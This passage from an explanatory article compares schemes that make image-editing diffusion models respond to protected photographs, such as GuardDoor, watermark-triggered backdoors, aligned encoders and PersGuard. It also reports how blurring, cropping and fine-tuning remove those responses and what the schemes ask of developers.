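| Slight Gaussian noise | 19.6 dB / 5.4 | 18.7 dB / 5.9 | 11.0 dB / 9.6 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 20.7 dB / 4.5 | 20.6 dB / 4.6 | 13.5 dB / 8.2 |
| DiffPure with SDXL | 20.9 dB / 4.5 | 20.3 dB / 4.8 | 12.0 dB / 9.0 |
| Upscaling | 20.2 dB / 4.9 | 19.2 dB / 5.5 | 11.7 dB / 9.2 |
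| IMPRESS | 21.0 dB / 4.1 | 18.9 dB / 5.5 | 15.5 dB / 7.2 |

GuardDoor scores higher after every kind of processing than the other two methods do with none. JPEG compression lowers its score by 1.8 points, more than the 1.1 for PhotoGuard and 1.5 for EditShield, so its advantage after compression comes from its much higher starting score. The scoring also favours GuardDoor somewhat, because GPT-4o was told to give 10 points only to a completely obscured picture, such as a black or grey one, and GuardDoor is designed to produce black images.

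IMPRESS, which looks for inconsistencies between an image and its reconstruction, is the most effective countermeasure. On a set of face photographs not used in training, it cut the LPIPS distance between protected and unprotected edits from 0.58 to 0.25. This average could combine many black pictures with some usable edits, and Zeng and colleagues don't report how many marked photographs stopped triggering the response.

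GuardDoor's mark is much less visible than PhotoGuard's or EditShield's, but the change is about the same size. Its PSNR is 27.7 dB, so a typical colour value changes by about 10 levels, as it did with the other two in the same test. GuardDoor's LPIPS is only 0.05, however, compared with 0.27 for PhotoGuard and 0.24 for EditShield.

### Blur, cropping and rotation

The GuardDoor paper lists "Gaussian blur" among its attacks, but its appendix describes added noise, so the results don't show what blurring would do. *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking* (2025) tested real blur on a similar scheme. Chen, Huang and colleagues trained InstructPix2Pix to return a fixed picture whenever the input contained an invisible watermark added with an existing tool. The table shows how often marked images triggered that picture.

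| Processing | StegaStamp watermark | RoSteALS watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 89% |
| JPEG compression | 85% | 87% |
| Gaussian noise | 82% | 62% |
| Gaussian blur | 20% | 19% |
| Cropping and resizing | 20% | 3% |
| Rotation | 2% | 1% |

The response mostly survives compression but not blurring, and cropping or rotating the image nearly eliminates it. Someone who wants to edit a photograph can do any of these in seconds. Training on cropped and blurred copies might help, but these results give no reason to expect a trained response to survive processing that the training left out.

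The scheme worked less well with a third watermark, VINE, which changed a typical colour value by about 3 levels, compared with 6 or 7 for StegaStamp. VINE triggered the fixed picture only 55% of the time, and 11% of unmarked images triggered it too. The researchers attribute the worse results to VINE moving the encoder's latent less.

### A response to 2/255

*Beyond User-Side Defenses* used a smaller perturbation, but designed it to move the latent. The perturbation comes from Mist, has a budget of 2/255, and changes a typical colour value by about 1.4 levels. Because the encoder already reacts to such a perturbation, it is probably easier to learn than a watermark of the same size.

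In a step they call alignment, the researchers retrained the encoder and the last part of the decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 3,602 paintings, so that protected paintings would decode to a high-contrast pattern and unprotected ones would decode normally. To test this, they used SDEdit to edit protected and clean versions of 100 other paintings, then measured LPIPS between the two edits of each painting.

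That distance was 0.225 with the ordinary model and 0.751 with the aligned model. PhotoGuard's encoder attack at 16/255 reached 0.605 in the *Universal Image Immunization* tests, although those used different images and a different model. An artist would therefore need only an eighth of that budget for an effect of at least similar size, if the imitator used the aligned model.

### Keeping the response when others fine-tune the model

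Anyone who downloads the aligned model can fine-tune it to remove the response. The attacker runs the public protection tool on some ordinary pictures and repeats the alignment, using each clean picture as the target instead of the pattern. One pass through 73 Monet paintings reduced the LPIPS distance from 0.751 to 0.121. This is lower than the ordinary model's distance, so the attack seems to have removed Mist's original effect as well. GuardDoor uses the same basic design and has no defence against this fine-tuning.

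The researchers tried to prevent this by simulating the attack during training. Let $\theta$ be the current weights and $\psi$ the weights after a simulated attack. The training minimizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)+\mathcal L_{\text{after}}(\psi)$$

The first term preserves the model's current behaviour on both protected and clean pictures. The second does the same for the model after the attack, and adds a penalty if the attacked model comes too close to reconstructing the clean picture from the protected one.

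Simulating only three to five steps of an attack didn't work because a real attack moves the weights much further. After ten passes, these short simulations had covered only 2 to 5% of that distance. The researchers therefore ran a simulated attack over the whole training set once per pass, recorded the total change in the weights, and started the short simulations with that change applied. The longer simulation covered 59% of the distance. The table shows the LPIPS distance between edits before and after a real attack. The last column shows the PSNR between unprotected pictures decoded by the new model and by the original one.

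| Model | Before the attack | After 1 pass | After 20 passes | Match on unprotected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.225 | – | – | – |
| Aligned | 0.751 | 0.121 | 0.118 | 30.9 dB |
| Aligned, short simulation | 0.764 | below 0.225 | 0.107 | 29.8 dB |
| Aligned, long simulation | 0.743 | 0.714 | 0.622 | 25.7 dB |

The long simulation clearly makes the response harder to remove, but how much harder varies between runs. A second run with the same settings kept 0.495 after 20 passes, compared with 0.622 in the first. After more than 20 passes, the first model no longer produced the planned pattern, and its edits became shapeless texture. The distance stays high even though the original response is gone, and the edits are still useless to an imitator.

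The researchers list several limits to these results. They tested one base model, one protection tool and one budget, and their only removal attack changed just the encoder and was not tuned to beat the defence. They didn't test purification, and a denoiser that removed most of a 2/255 change might leave too little to trigger the response. One of the 100 paintings never triggered it. They describe the result as a delay for someone with a single consumer graphics card, not as security.

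### Training a model to resist copying a person

Some schemes for developers require no change to the photographs. In *Perturb a Model, Not an Image*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) alter a generator to prevent anyone from personalizing it to a particular person. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few photographs of that person, calculates at each step a correction that would make the personalization fail, and applies the combined corrections to the original model.

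*PersGuard* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) plants a response in the model that is meant to remain after fine-tuning on the protected subject. The model then draws something else, such as Superman instead of the person. In tests on objects and animals, the similarity between generated pictures and the real subject fell from 0.84 to 0.30.

Unlike with Anti-DreamBooth, old photographs without a perturbation don't undermine the protection. But Liu and colleagues let the stranger fine-tune the model for only 50 steps, far fewer than the 1,000 or so that personalization may involve. The basic version also became much weaker when the stranger used a different rare word and caption. Training with varied words and captions made the protection more reliable.

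### What the schemes ask of developers and users

All these schemes fail if a stranger uses another model. Liu and colleagues consider this uncommon because most people rely on popular public models. That is reasonable for casual users, but a determined user has an obvious reason to switch when the protected model doesn't do what they want. The original weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1 have been public for years, and anyone can undo GuardDoor by restoring the original encoder. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* assumes that nobody can obtain the unmodified parts, which could hold only for a new model whose developer releases only the protected version.

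A company that hosts its own editor has more control, since users can't replace or fine-tune the weights. But it could also leave the editor unchanged and run a separate program that detects the mark and blocks the request, much as its safety filter already blocks prohibited pictures.

Changing the editor lets the artist's perturbation be fainter partly by making everyone's results slightly worse, including for people who don't use protection. In the long-simulation model, a typical colour value in an unprotected picture differed by about 13 levels from the original model's output, which is more than PhotoGuard adds to a protected photograph. The typical error measured against the pictures themselves rose from 11 to 15 levels.

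Fine-tuning for GuardDoor changes the model's reconstructions less, with a PSNR of 33.7 dB between those made before and after. However, every picture the model generates passes through the same decoder that produces the mark. If those pictures contain similar errors, the model might refuse to edit its own output. Zeng and colleagues did not report testing this or a false-alarm rate on ordinary photographs.

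No developer appears to have announced a model that responds this way. Salman and colleagues expected that regulation might be needed to get developers to cooperate, and Lee and colleagues argue that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR already place the duty on providers instead of individuals.

The closest voluntary schemes let artists exclude their work from training, but don't stop anyone from editing it. Stability AI agreed to consider such requests for Stable Diffusion 3, according to The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. In May 2024, OpenAI announced a tool for identifying copyrighted works, but it missed its own 2025 deadline, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025).
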